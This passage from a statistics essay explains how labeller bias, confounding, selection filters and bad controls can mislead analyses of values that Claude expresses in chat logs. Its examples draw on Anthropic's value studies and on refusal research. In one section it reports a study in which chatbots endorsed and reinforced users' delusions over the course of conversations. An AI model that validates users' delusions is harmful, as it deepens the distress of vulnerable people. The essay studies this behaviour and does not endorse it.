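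Claude labelled Claude's own conversations. Huang and colleagues note that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness, but may also be better at recognizing the principles behind another Claude model's response. The evidence on whether models favour their own answers, or those of related models, is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of models favouring their own family. Both studies tested judgements of quality or acceptability, not of which values a text expresses. If Claude over-recorded helpfulness equally in every context, that alone wouldn't create a difference between contexts, but it would be a bigger problem in a comparison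 between Claude and another company's model.

### How often machine labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than another. Most claims about values and contexts take the same form. GPT-4o did best, but its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in another 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time.

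Those models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer errors. But accuracy did not reliably predict whether a conclusion would be correct. Some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Mistakes were most common near the threshold for statistical significance. Many of the residuals in the Claude study are far above it, which protects them against small random errors, though not against errors that differ systematically between contexts.

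Yang and Wang also found large changes in the estimated size of an effect. They replaced human graders' essay scores from a randomized trial of a literacy programme with scores from eight language models. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, of Russian state television, some models' labels supported the original finding that news reports tend to credit officials with good economic news, while other models' labels suggested that reports tend to blame officials for bad news.

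### Preventing and correcting the errors

The simplest precaution is to hide the context from the labeller. In an experiment, researchers can submit each response without the prompt and replace words such as "partner" and "flatmate" with "the other person". This helps with human readers too. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examined the pay of remote jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings. A reader's judgements of whether a job was remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. But hiding text can also remove evidence the labeller needs. In 6 to 12% of postings, removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence that the job was remote. Similarly, some responses show a value only in light of the question, so a labeller that can't see the question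 may miss that value.

Researchers can also have people label a random sample within each context, which should include responses where the labeller found no values. In Farahat's data, a language model wrongly marked fewer than 1% of non-remote jobs as remote, so checking only the postings it had marked as remote would have suggested that the labels were accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. The remote label in that study corresponds to a context feature, so the task labels in a log need checking as well as the value labels.

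*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers steered a model towards particular values and collected 3,060 human ratings of steered and unsteered responses. People rated the target values 0.19 points higher in the steered responses, so the difference didn't appear only in the machine labels.

Labelling the data again with a second model is an easy way to test whether a result depends on the choice of labeller. If the two models give different answers, as in the study of Russian television, the result is sensitive to that choice. If they agree, they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

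Human labels can also correct the machine's estimate. The method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, takes the average of the machine labels over all the data and subtracts the machine's average error on a small sample that people have labelled:

corrected rate = (machine average on all responses) − (average of machine label minus human label on the sample).

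In the invented example, the machine overstates the rate by an average of 0.8 points for flatmates and 6.2 points for partners. Subtracting these errors from 10.8% and 16.2% gives 10% in both contexts. Researchers have to estimate the error separately for each context, because subtracting one pooled figure from both rates would leave the false 5.4-point difference unchanged. With 500 human labels in each context and a very large number of machine labels, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference would be about ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.7 points from the human labels alone.

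*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor machine labels make the method less precise but don't bias it, provided that the labeller didn't learn from the conversations used for the correction. Researchers therefore shouldn't refine their labelling prompt on those conversations.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the same idea to each text:

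corrected label = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Here g is the human label predicted from the machine label and other recorded features, Y is the actual human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that text for human labelling. If people label one text in 100, each error they find is multiplied by 100 to account for errors in the texts they didn't read. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression. They can also sample rare contexts more heavily, as long as they know π for every text and it is never zero. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

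Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections greatly reduced false positives but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points, compared with simply mixing human and machine labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

No correction can fix an unclear definition. In simulations for *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete codebook (the written rules for applying a label) biased the results even after correction with design-based supervised learning, and even when the machine made almost no errors. If researchers haven't decided whether a prayer written on request expresses Claude's devotion, their human labels will have the same ambiguity.

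The corrections also require a person to read a random sample of the text. This is easy in an experiment and possible with public collections such as WildChat, but Huang and colleagues' privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations in their main sample, so π was zero for every conversation in it. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that replaces human labels with at least three imperfect labels for each text. In principle, several labeller models could supply these without anyone reading a conversation, but models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes.

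## How can differences between users and tasks mislead a log analysis?

A log analysis can mislead even if every label is correct, because users choose what to ask, how to word it and which model to use. Two groups of logged conversations therefore usually differ in many ways at once. A comparison of three Claude models in *Values in the Wild* shows how much this can matter.

### A difference that reverses

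Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with two versions of Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model. Overall, Opus strongly resisted users' values at least three times as often as either version of Sonnet. But when the researchers compared the models on the same two common tasks, creative writing and software development, Opus resisted least in both.

| Conversations with strong resistance | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
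|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Software development | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The two lower figures for 3.5 Sonnet come from the study's main sample, which also includes a small share of conversations with other models.

An overall rate is an average over tasks, weighted by how often people bring each task to the model:

overall rate = Σ (task's share of conversations) × (rate within that task).

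All three models resisted far more often in creative writing than in software development, so a model that people use mainly for fiction will tend to have a higher overall rate. If people used the models only for these two tasks, fiction might make up 90% of Opus's conversations and 20% of 3.7 Sonnet's. With the real rates from the table, Opus would then strongly resist in 0.9 × 7.9 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 7.1% of conversations, and 3.7 Sonnet in 0.2 × 10.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.3%. Opus would look three times as resistant even though it resists less in each task.

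Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of whether language models can spot statistical pitfalls, defines it as an association that reverses or disappears when the data are split by a confounder. In the imagined case, the confounder is the task, which affects both the choice of model and the amount of resistance.

Pooling can also hide a real change. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer in one respect makes it less fair in others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separating them by context showed that the models had become significantly less fair in ambiguous cases about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

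The overall rate of 9.5% is still the right measure of how often Opus users met strong resistance, but it doesn't show whether Opus would resist a given request more than Sonnet would.

### What the Opus figures leave open

The two matched tasks don't show that Opus would resist less in general. A full case of Simpson's paradox would need the reversal to hold in every broad task group, or at least after averaging over the same mix of tasks.

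Creative writing made up 15.3% of Opus's tasks, so it contributed only about 1.2 percentage points of Opus's 9.5% rate of strong resistance, and software contributed none. Outside creative writing, Opus strongly resisted in about 9.8% of conversations. The corresponding figure for 3.7 Sonnet must be below its overall rate of 2.1%, because its rate in creative writing was higher than that. So most of Opus's extra resistance came from tasks for which there is no matched comparison. People may have brought Opus more requests that any Claude model would refuse, or Opus may have refused more readily, and the published figures are consistent with both.

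The Opus sample was also small, with 9,218 subjective conversations compared with more than 300,000 in each of the other two samples. About 1,400 of the Opus conversations were creative writing, so the 7.9% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gap between Opus and the main sample is only about twice that error, though the gap between Opus and 3.7 Sonnet is more certain. Software was no more common than creative writing among Opus's tasks, so at 3.7 Sonnet's rate we would expect at most four software conversations with strong resistance. The true number may also be above zero, because Clio's minimum size applies to combinations of categories as well as to single clusters, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

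The matching was approximate too. The main sample came from the week before the other two and included some Opus conversations. Each sample also had its own task clusters, which the researchers paired by description, such as "Generate structured creative fiction across diverse literary genres" with "Assist with creative writing and storytelling across diverse fictional genres". Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each goes into only one cluster. Even with a perfect match on "creative writing", one model's users might want bedtime stories and another's might want explicit fiction.

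Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus's more "values-laden" tendencies persist after controlling for task, and some of their evidence supports this. In creative writing, Opus strongly supported the user's values in 58.7% of conversations, compared with 40.2% in the main sample and 37.2% for 3.7 Sonnet. In software development, it expressed the most common values more often than the other models did. But it strongly supported the user's values less often in software development (10.2%) than the others did (12.5% and 15.6%), and it strongly resisted them less often in both tasks. The conclusion therefore holds for how often Opus expressed values in these tasks, but not for how often it resisted the user's values.

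The mix of tasks does seem to explain much of another difference, which is how often the labeller model found no user values to respond to. This happened in 19.1% of Opus's conversations, 35.7% of 3.5 Sonnet's and 37.2% of 3.7 Sonnet's. Within the matched tasks, the gaps between Opus and the two Sonnet models shrink from 17 or 18 points to between 2 and 7. Huang and colleagues attribute Opus's low figure to its heavier use for writing that involves values.

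### Who writes, and to which model

Users choose different models for different tasks. Anthropic (2026) found in an *Economic Index report* that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. If Claude expresses efficiency mainly when it writes code, Opus will appear to express efficiency more than other models, even if every model responds identically to the same prompt. The pattern of choices may also change over time. In the 2025 sample, the most common uses of Claude 3 Opus were academic papers and fiction.

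Different types of user also word their prompts differently, which can produce an association between a topic and a value. For example, Claude might mention healthy boundaries in 40% of its responses to people who use the vocabulary of therapy and 5% of its responses to everyone else, whatever the topic. If half the people who ask about partners write that way, but only a tenth of those who ask about flatmates do, Claude will mention healthy boundaries in 22.5% of its responses about partners and 8.5% of those about flatmates. Yet changing "partner" to "flatmate" in any of these prompts would not change how likely Claude is to mention healthy boundaries.

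Wording can confound a comparison in this way only if it both affects the response and varies with the context feature. There is some evidence that it varies. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed the opening prompts of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, separating how people phrased a request from what they requested. Most users settled on a limited set of phrasings within a few conversations, and patterns from their early prompts were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. Users also phrased requests differently for different kinds of task, most noticeably when they wanted social or emotional support. The study didn't measure expressed values, so it doesn't show how much these habits change a model's answers.

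Comparing people within the same task removes only some of the difference between user types. Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. Among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, the gap fell to about three points. It rose to about four after further controls for the model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, or the people who joined early may have been more skilled from the start. Those who joined early and gave up aren't in the data, which would make experience look more helpful than it is.

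The 2026 comparison of languages has the same problem, despite its controls. Anthropic notes that users' age, profession and region may also shape Claude's values through subtler differences in tone and style. If people who write to Claude in Hindi are younger on average than those who write in Russian, some of the extra warmth in Hindi could be a response to how younger people write.

### Changing dates and heavy users

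A value can become more or less common over time because people start using a model for different things. According to Anthropic, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter holidays and an influx of more casual users contributed to the shift. If Claude expressed "academic integrity" in a fifth of coursework conversations and nowhere else, that value would have fallen from 3.8% to 2.4% of all conversations without any change in how Claude answers students.

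Product changes can have the same effect. Programmers have been moving from the Claude.ai website to tools such as Claude Code, which don't go through the website, and computing tasks on the website fell by 18% between August 2025 and February 2026. Values associated with programming would become rarer in the website's logs, even though people may be asking Claude for more code than before.

People can also change how they write prompts when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues found that people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting with their phrasing again. Logs from before and after a release may therefore differ in their prompts as well as in the model, even if the same people are using the service for the same tasks.

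Most log studies count conversations, which gives heavy users more weight. Zhu and colleagues excluded WildChat users with three or fewer conversations and classed about a quarter of the rest as long-term users, who accounted for 42% of the conversations. The imbalance can be much greater in a small sample. Opus's 9.5% rate of strong resistance amounts to about 880 conversations, and 50 people who each made ten attempts that week to get around its safeguards would account for more than half of them. The published figures neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

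Repeated conversations from the same person also make a result look more certain than it is. The formula for the adjusted residual assumes that conversations are independent. If each user contributed ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the value from the usual formula. A residual of 7 would then fall to about 4.2, just below the study's threshold of 4.33. Researchers can allow for this if they know which conversations belong to the same person. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, and the researchers grouped messages by participant when calculating standard errors.

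### When the response affects what gets counted

The Claude study kept only subjective conversations, and this filter could create a false association. The labeller model that applied it received the whole transcript, including Claude's responses, and had instructions to classify a conversation that changed course by "the predominant nature of the interaction". Claude's responses could therefore affect whether a conversation entered the sample.

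Someone might ask how to see a partner's location on a phone. If Claude only lists the steps, the conversation looks like technical help and the filter will probably drop it. If Claude adds a few paragraphs about trust and healthy boundaries, the filter is more likely to keep it.

Suppose Claude mentions healthy boundaries in exactly 10% of 1,000 conversations that ask phone questions like that one, and in exactly 10% of 1,000 conversations that openly ask for relationship advice. The filter keeps 90% of the advice conversations, whether or not Claude mentions boundaries. It also keeps 90% of the phone conversations that mention boundaries, but only 20% of those that don't. The sample then contains 900 advice conversations and 270 phone conversations, with 90 mentions of boundaries in each group. Phone questions therefore appear to elicit healthy boundaries far more often than advice requests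 do (33% versus 10%), although the true rates are equal.

This is a case of Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* explains that the paradox arises when an analysis is restricted to a group chosen by something that two separate factors both influence. Here those factors are the topic and the response. Neither a larger sample nor perfect value labels would help.

We don't know how much this affected the Claude study. Reviewers agreed with the filter's decision to keep or drop a conversation in 97.8% of the 90 cases they checked. This shows that the filter mostly followed its definition of subjectivity, but Claude's response could still have affected the decision. The effect is probably small for questions such as "Should I change careers?", which would pass whatever Claude replied. It matters more for practical questions that are close to the line between subjective and not.

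The filter could also have affected the comparison between models. It kept 62.1% of Opus's conversations but only 43.1% of 3.7 Sonnet's from the same week. Huang and colleagues link this to what people asked Opus to write. If Opus also introduced values into answers that Sonnet kept factual, more of Opus's borderline conversations would have passed the filter, and Opus would look more values-laden partly because of how the sample was chosen. The 2026 study of languages may have a similar problem, since it also kept only subjective tasks.

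A filter that read only the user's first message would avoid the problem, since Claude hasn't written anything yet. But it would miss conversations that begin with a factual question and turn personal later.

### Who said it first?

When users of 3.7 Sonnet expressed "healthy boundaries" as a value, Claude expressed it too in 53.6% of conversations. A user may have written that they needed better boundaries with their partner, and Claude agreed. Or Claude may have suggested setting boundaries, and the user replied that healthy boundaries were what they wanted. The labels that Huang and colleagues used don't record whether the user or Claude expressed the value first, so both conversations would look the same.

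Other findings about conversations have the same ambiguity. The Oxford researchers who received aggregate data from Anthropic found that Claude's warmth was correlated with more positive users, and its refusal or disagreement with users pushing back. Users may push back because Claude refused, or Claude may disagree because a user is pressing it to do something it shouldn't. Both could happen several times in a long conversation.

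In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages to study how users and chatbots influence each other. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the odds that the user or the chatbot would endorse one later. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong at first but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started at less than a quarter of that strength but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. A model that allowed influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user.

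The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence on its later ones. If the same is true of expressed values, a model that mentions healthy boundaries early in a conversation may keep returning to them whatever the user writes next. A single label for the whole conversation can't distinguish this repetition from a response to the user.

Mehta and colleagues point out that a cause must come before its effect, but the order of messages doesn't establish a cause, because something unrecorded can influence both sides. A user who has stopped sleeping might write stranger messages all night and draw stranger replies, which would make each side's messages predict the other's. The labels could also exaggerate the link between neighbouring messages, because the labeller model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it judged. People who donated their logs after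 a delusional episode are also not typical users.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) illustrates how much differences between conversations can inflate such estimates. It used simulated conversations to study when users and assistants attribute minds to themselves or each other. When the researchers pooled all conversations, one kind of statement by the user appeared to raise the frequency of a related kind in the assistant's next message by 17.1 points. The estimate fell to 10.9 points when they compared messages within the same conversation. The estimated effect of the assistant on the user fell from 7.0 points to 2.1. Most of the assistant's apparent influence arose because some conversations contained more of both kinds of statement.

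Analysts can reduce the ambiguity by looking only at the user's first message and the model's first response, because the response can't have influenced a message that came before it. This discards most of a long conversation, and it doesn't remove the influence of earlier conversations. For example, if Claude advised a user last week to set healthy boundaries, the user may open today's conversation by asking how to keep them.

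## When can statistical methods recover causes from logs?

Comparing Claude models only on creative writing holds the task constant, which removes it as a confounder. Statisticians call this *adjustment*, and it works for any confounder that a log records well.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether mentioning medication makes a model more likely to express caution. In this invented example, all the users are patients or clinicians. The model replies cautiously to 60% of patients and 20% of clinicians, perhaps because clinicians write in professional terms, and these rates stay the same whether or not anyone mentions medication. Patients write 80% of the conversations that mention medication and 20% of the rest. The raw rates of caution are then

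with medication: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

without medication: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

The gap of 24 points comes entirely from who is writing. To remove it, the analyst gives both groups the same mix of users:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | X = x, U = u) · P(U = u).

U is the user type, and P(U = u) is that type's share of all conversations, with and without medication. If the log holds equal numbers of conversations with and without medication, patients write half of the total, and the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% in both groups. The adjusted difference is zero, and would be zero for any other mix of users.

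This calculation gives a causal effect only if U includes every confounder. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that each type of user appears in both contexts. If every clinician mentioned medication, the log would contain no replies to clinicians who didn't, and no statistical method could supply them.

Adjusting for a badly measured confounder can leave most of the bias in place. Logs rarely record who is a patient, so the analyst might ask a labeller model to guess. If it guesses correctly for 80% of patients and 80% of clinicians, adjusting for its guesses shrinks the false gap only from 24 points to 17.6. The adjustment treats users with the same label as alike, but they still differ between the two sets of conversations. Among users labelled as patients, 94% are patients in the medication conversations, but only 50% are in the others.

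### Matching, weighting and machine learning

With two user types, a small table of rates is enough. Real conversations also differ in length, tone, topic and much else, which gives far too many combinations to tabulate. Several methods can make groups comparable on many features at once, but they generally need a separate record for each conversation.

*Matching* pairs each conversation that has the feature with a similar one that lacks it. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) used matching to study whether users give richer replies when a chatbot asks curious questions. It paired only conversations with the same model family and broad topic, then chose the closest match on features such as how much the user had already written. One advantage of matching is that readers can inspect the pairs and judge whether they are alike. But it discards every conversation without a good match. Kireyev,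 who studied whether users keep writing after a refusal, matched refused prompts with near-identical ones that the same model had answered. For Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, 537 refusals yielded only 61 pairs.

*Propensity weighting* keeps all the conversations but counts some more than others. The propensity is the probability that a conversation has the feature, given everything else the log records about it. A conversation with the feature gets a weight of 1/propensity, and one without it gets 1/(1 − propensity). In the medication example, the propensity is 0.8 for patients and 0.2 for clinicians, so each patient who mentions medication counts 1.25 times and each clinician who mentions it counts five times. If 800 patients and 200 clinicians mention it, each group has a weighted count of 1,000, and the weighted rate of caution is 40%.

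Weighting becomes unreliable when propensities are close to 0 or 1. A conversation that lacks the feature despite a propensity of 0.98 gets a weight of 50, so a few such conversations can determine the result. Kireyev encountered this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts. Nearly half of those prompts had an estimated probability of refusal above 0.9, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

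*Double machine learning* suits logs with hundreds of recorded features. One machine learning model predicts whether a conversation mentions medication, and another predicts whether the response expresses caution, both from the remaining features. The analyst then checks whether the errors in the two predictions go together:

effect = Σ (X − X̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (X − X̂)².

X̂ and Ŷ are the predictions. The estimate is positive if conversations that unexpectedly mention medication also tend to get unexpectedly cautious replies. In the medication example, the prediction errors are unrelated, so the estimate is zero. The analyst trains the prediction models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that the models can't memorize the conversations they are predicting. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the method adjusts flexibly for confounders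 in the data but not for those missing from it.

Adjustment can change a result substantially. Kireyev's main method combined predictions of the outcome with propensity weights. In the raw data, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal from Koala-13b, another open model. After adjustment, the difference was 3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send such prompts are less likely to continue, whatever the model replies. For the original GPT-4, the difference was still 17 points after adjustment.

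Kireyev analysed the data in four ways and got mostly similar results. This suggests that the results depend little on the choice of method, but it is not evidence that no confounder is missing, because all four analyses assume that. The estimates are also specific to the users studied. For one fixed version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 percentage points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

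### Adjusting for the text itself

Kireyev represented each prompt with an embedding and a risk score, and adjusted for both. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, gives two reasons to adjust for text. The text can stand in for an unrecorded confounder, as when the phrase "my patient" suggests that the user is a clinician, or the wording can itself be the confounder.

Text is less reliable when it only stands in for the confounder. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) points out that matching on propensities estimated from text is biased in general when the real confounder is unobserved. This problem is easier to avoid when studying expressed values, because user type can affect a given model's response only through the input, which some logs record in full.

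That reasoning holds for a first reply. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) assume that a hidden trait of the user does not affect a model's output once we know the input and the model, but note that this generally fails over several rounds. The user reads the first reply before deciding what to write next, and the next reply depends on what the user writes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) shows that comparing logged messages mixes the effect of a message with differences in the conversations before it.

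Even for a first reply, adjusting for the complete input violates the overlap condition, because the feature is part of the input. Once we fix every word, a prompt either mentions medication or doesn't, so the propensity is always 0 or 1. The analyst instead has to adjust for everything in the text except the feature, and so has to decide where the feature ends, such as whether it includes a dose named in a prompt about medication.

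Kireyev doesn't face this problem, because a refusal comes after the prompt and depends partly on random sampling. In one pair of conversations, two users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who kept writing. No similar random process determines whether a user asks about a partner or a flatmate.

Adjusting for text also requires access to the text. Public collections provide it, but they skew towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

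### Three models and twenty languages

In its July 2026 study, Anthropic adjusted for several possible confounders at once. The table shows which way Claude's values leaned on each of the study's four axes across 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages.

| Axis | Models with opposite leans (standard deviations from the mean, where published) | Languages with opposite leans |
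|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Sonnet 4.6 towards deference (0.14), Opus 4.7 towards caution (0.24) | Arabic towards deference, English towards caution |
| Warmth or rigour | Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth (0.17), Opus 4.6 towards rigour (0.10) | Hindi and Arabic towards warmth, English and Russian towards rigour |
| Depth or brevity | Opus 4.7 towards depth (0.23), Sonnet 4.6 towards brevity (0.14) | English towards depth, Arabic towards brevity |
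| Candour or execution | Opus 4.7 towards candour, Opus 4.6 towards execution | Dutch towards candour, Indonesian towards execution |

Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution, often warning users of risks they hadn't asked about. Sonnet 4.6 more often comforted users without judgment and affirmed their ideas. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point and do only what was asked. Differences between languages were largest on the warmth-to-rigour and candour-to-execution axes.

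Anthropic calls the differences between models "small relative to the variation across conversations". On the axis from deference to caution, the three models' published averages are about −0.14, −0.09 and +0.24. Squaring these figures and averaging them gives a rough estimate that the choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variation between conversations on that axis. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, so they leave most of it out. Two of the axes also pair values that aren't true opposites, since Claude could express both depth and brevity in one conversation, or both candour and execution.

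Chance does not plausibly explain the model averages, because each is based on about 103,000 conversations. If the conversations were independent, each average would have a standard error of around 0.003 standard deviations. The more serious question is whether the groups of conversations are comparable.

Anthropic says it controlled for task, topic and the values users expressed, to exclude differences in "what users were asking about or how they asked". Task and topic are reasonably good measures of what users asked about, but expressed values are only part of how they asked. For example, two users may both say they value honesty, but one may write a nervous paragraph and the other a curt line.

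Sampling equally from each combination of model and language keeps differences between models from being confused with differences between languages, because each model has the same mix of languages and vice versa. But users still chose their model and language, so neither was randomly assigned.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, which is a further source of doubt. If it mistook ordinary politeness in Hindi for warmth, the result could look much like a real difference in Claude's answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels manually and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias between languages. The model profiles also match how Anthropic's staff and users describe the models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the axes track something real. This is some support, but as The Decoder notes, agreement with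 Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check.

The right controls depend on the question. A person choosing a language might ask how Claude would have answered the same request in Russian instead of Hindi. That comparison should hold fixed the user's values and everything else about the request except its language. Someone concerned with fairness might ask instead whether Hindi speakers as a group receive warmer answers than Russian speakers. If Hindi speakers more often say that they value kindness, and Claude responds more warmly as a result, controlling for users' values would hide part of the difference between the groups. Anthropic describes its result as what happens "given the same kind of request", which is close to the first question.

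### Controls that a reply can change

Controlling for user-expressed values has a drawback even for that first question, because users sometimes pick up values from the model. For example, if Opus 4.7 warns about the risks of leaving a job, the user may reply that security matters to them after all.

Economists use the term *bad control* for a control that may itself result from the thing under study. Using one can distort a comparison. For example, if the user's new concern for security leads the model to give further warnings, those warnings are part of the effect of choosing Opus 4.7. Comparing only users who expressed the same concern removes that part of the effect, so the adjusted difference is too small.

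A bad control can also make two models appear to differ on an outcome where they behave identically. Suppose 1,000 people use model A and 1,000 use model B, and half of each group arrive worried. Both models give cautious advice to 60% of the worried users and 20% of the others, so both are cautious 40% of the time. Worried users always say that safety matters to them. Model B also often asks users what matters most, which prompts half of its unworried users to mention safety too.

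| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who mention safety | 500, all worried | 750, of whom 500 worried |
| Cautious advice to those users | 60% | 47% |
| Cautious advice to the other users | 20% | 20% |
| Overall rate of cautious advice | 40% | 40% |
| Rate after controlling for mentions of safety | 45% | 37% |

The raw comparison is correct here, and controlling for whether users mention safety creates an eight-point gap. Model B's questions prompt unworried users to mention safety, and those users get less cautious advice.

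With some exceptions, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for anything determined after the treatment, which here is the model or the language. It also warns that some variables fixed before the treatment can introduce bias. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) found that double machine learning, which can select controls automatically, is very sensitive to just a few bad ones. An analyst who gives this method every label in a log may therefore do worse than one who carefully picks a few.

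Bad controls are easy to include by accident. *What Makes a Question Curious?* matched on features it describes as fixed before the chatbot's question, including total conversation length. But total length isn't settled until the conversation ends, and a good question may keep a user talking. Anthropic's labels for task and topic could have the same problem, since they also describe the whole conversation.

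There is still a good case for controlling for user-expressed values. Many users state what they want before the model responds, and Anthropic found in its 2025 study that Claude is disproportionately likely to repeat the values users express. If people who want encouragement tend to choose Sonnet 4.6, leaving out their stated values would make Sonnet look warmer than it is. Whether to include the control therefore depends on how often users state values first and how often they pick them up from the model.

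Researchers could avoid most of the dilemma by recording the user's values from the first message alone, which would still capture much of what the user wanted from the conversation. They could also run the analysis with and without the control. If Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations in one version and 0.22 in the other, including the control would hardly matter. If the lean disappeared in one version, researchers would need to explain why before relying on it.

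### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Nobody can prove that a log records every confounder, but a *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for the result.

The simplest version multiplies two numbers. In the medication example, being a patient raises the rate of caution by 40 percentage points, and the share of patients is 60 percentage points higher in conversations about medication. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.6 gives 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which is the entire raw gap.

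The same calculation works for Anthropic's study. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If an unrecorded user habit, such as describing worst cases, pushed a response a full standard deviation towards caution, it would have to be 38 percentage points more common among Opus 4.7's users to explain the gap, even after the controls for task, topic and stated values. A habit with half that effect would have to be 76 points more common. Differences of that size seem unlikely between people doing similar things on the same website, so most of this gap probably comes from the models. Small gaps are much weaker evidence of a difference between models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.06 standard deviations in their lean towards brevity, which a habit with a full standard deviation's effect would explain if it were six points more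 common among one model's users.

For matched pairs, Kireyev uses a more formal method developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Suppose two conversations match on everything recorded, except that only one mentions medication. Without hidden confounding, each was equally likely to be the one that did. The analyst then supposes that an unrecorded trait could make the odds of mentioning medication up to Γ (gamma) times as high for one conversation as for the other, and assumes the worst case, in which this trait also predicts the outcome almost perfectly. The analyst reports the smallest Γ at which the finding is no longer statistically significant.

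For example, an analyst might find 100 pairs in which exactly one response was cautious, and in 70 of them the cautious response was to the prompt about medication. Chance alone would produce 70 or more about once in 25,000 tries. Yet a Γ of only 1.6 would undermine the finding, because the expected number could then be about 62 instead of 50, and 70 would no longer be surprising.

Kireyev treats values of Γ above 3 as strong and values below 1.5 as suggestive. Six of the 13 main estimates had values above 3. How reassuring that is depends on which variables the analysis might have left out. In the medication example, the odds of mentioning medication are 16 times as high for patients as for clinicians. If the analyst had failed to record user type, a Γ of 3 would not have protected the estimate against that omission.

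### Experiments inside a product

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid many of these assumptions with an A/B test that randomly assigns users to the two versions. Both groups will then have about the same proportions of patients, clinicians, and people with any trait that nobody recorded.

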